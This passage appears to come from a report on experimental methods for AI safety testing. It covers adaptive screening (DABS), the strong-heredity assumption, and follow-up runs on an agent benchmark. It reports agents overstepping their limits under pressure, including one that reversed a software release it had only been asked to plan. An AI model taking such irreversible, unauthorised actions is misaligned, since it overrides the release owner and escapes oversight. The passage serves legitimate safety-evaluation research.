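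Conditional effects are less useful when no main effect matches the interaction in size. In the phishing experiment on Gemini 3 Flash, the interaction was −13.7 points, while the main effects were +32.0 and +0.9. No conditional effect is close to zero, so none can replace a pair of effects. Even when the method works, the simpler explanation may be wrong, so the tester might use the method only to choose the first follow-up run.

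### Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening

Choosing each run based on the previous results requires a new calculation every time, which can be slow with many factors. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (DABS), a method from researchers mostly at KU Leuven, does most of the computation before the experiment starts. It trains a neural network on simulated screening experiments to choose the next combination of factor settings based on the results so far. The training rewards information about which factors and interactions are active, but not more precise estimates of their size. After the last run, a sampling algorithm estimates the probability that each effect is active.

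The tests used simulated data based on three published experiments. The main measure was F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of active factors that the method finds with the share of selected factors that are active. The most informative comparison is with a fixed design optimised under the same statistical model, since the only difference is whether the design adapts to the results.

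| Task | Runs | F1, DABS | F1, fixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 factors, main effects | 4 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 15 factors, main effects | 16 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 26 factors, main effects | 16 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 6 factors, interactions | 14 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 8 factors, interactions | 24 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Adapting helped mainly when there were far fewer runs than factors. Even then, a simpler method that gradually discards factors did better with only four runs (0.29). With 15 factors, the advantage over the fixed design had disappeared by ten runs. With 26 factors, DABS also made fewer false discoveries (30% of the factors it selected, compared with 38% for the fixed design). For interactions, it had a statistically clear advantage only with six factors and 14 runs.

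F1 treats missed factors and false alarms as equally bad. Woods and Lewis note that experimenters often care more about missed factors, because nobody investigates them further. The same is probably true of safety tests. The 95% intervals for effect sizes were too narrow for interactions. They contained the true value for only about 75% of active interactions, compared with 92% to 93% of correctly identified main effects.

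These gains seem modest for language models, because a tester who can switch settings automatically rarely has to screen 15 settings in eight runs. The method also assumes normally distributed noise, which suits a failure rate estimated from many outputs much better when the rate is near 50% than when it is near zero.

#### What strong heredity rules out

A more serious problem is that DABS assumes strong heredity. Let zᵢ be 1 if factor i is active and 0 if it is not. The probability that the interaction between factors i and j is active is then

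π_int × zᵢ × zⱼ,

where π_int was 0.5 in the three case studies. If either factor is inactive, this probability is zero, and no amount of data can change it.

In the phishing experiment on Gemini 3 Flash, the user prompt had almost no main effect but interacted strongly with the system prompt. DABS has to classify the user prompt as active, with a main effect close to zero, because it cannot combine an inactive user prompt with an active interaction. Its statistical model allows this but makes it less probable. With the case study's settings for interactions and 16 balanced runs, an estimated main effect of exactly zero favours "inactive" by about eight to one if the noise level is known, though strong evidence of the interaction could outweigh that.

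The greater danger is that DABS may never collect such evidence. According to the paper, the network first looks for active main effects and then uses later runs to test interactions among the factors it has found. It would therefore tend to drop a setting with no main effect before testing its interactions. The mismatch between a clean-up tool and its prompt would be even harder to find, because neither setting has a main effect. Apart from a robustness check in an appendix, the published tests could not reveal this weakness, because their simulated data followed the same heredity rule as the method.

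### Changing one suspected setting

Once a tester suspects a setting, the most direct test is to change only that setting in a configuration that fails. The three informative follow-up runs for FORGE-BENCH are similar, because each differs from the run with everything on by one setting. Removing pressure leaves D and O, restoring the limits leaves P and O, and removing the tool leaves P and D.

Ying and colleagues carried out one of these tests in ten domains outside the factorial experiment, including cloud recovery, customer refunds and content moderation. They first ran five models five times in each domain with high pressure, degraded limits and the unsafe tool. Of these 250 trajectories, 62% failed. They then replayed the same tasks with the same models, pressure and tools, but kept the original limits visible throughout. None of the 250 new trajectories failed.

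In one task, the agent was supposed to plan how to reverse a faulty software release, but not carry out the plan. If the automatic check failed, the agent was supposed to report this and wait for the release owner. In one example, the summary left out those limits and the agent reversed the release itself. The same model asked the owner for permission when a summary included the limits.

The test shows that, in these ten domains, restoring the limits prevented the failures even though the agent was under pressure and could still use the tool. This conclusion doesn't depend on heredity, sparsity or a choice of prior. The difference is far too large to be noise, and it appeared in every domain and every model. Before the limits were restored, failure rates ranged from 20% to 100% across domains and from 30% to 92% across models.

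But the result identifies only part of the cause. In the first table in this section, it corresponds to comparing the run with everything on to the run with P and O. A fall to zero rules out P and O alone as the explanation. It does not rule out D with O, P with D, or all three together, because each also predicts a large fall when the limits return. Pressure was high and the tool was available in all 500 trajectories, so these data cannot show whether either was necessary. The factorial experiment tested this in its own six domains, where runs with D and O but no pressure still failed 49.3% of the time.

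The change also restored two things at once, the agent's full history and its limits, because the condition with degraded limits had replaced the history with a short summary. Either could have helped. The missing limits are the likely cause of the failures, rather than the shortened history, because summaries that kept the limits also led to no failures in four of these domains.

Zero failures in 250 independent trajectories gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.2% on the failure rate for this mix of models and tasks. The bound does not cover new domains. With the limits intact, pressure high and the tool available, agents in the six domains of the factorial experiment still failed in 10% of trajectories. Keeping the limits in view is worth doing, but operators can't rely on it to prevent every failure.
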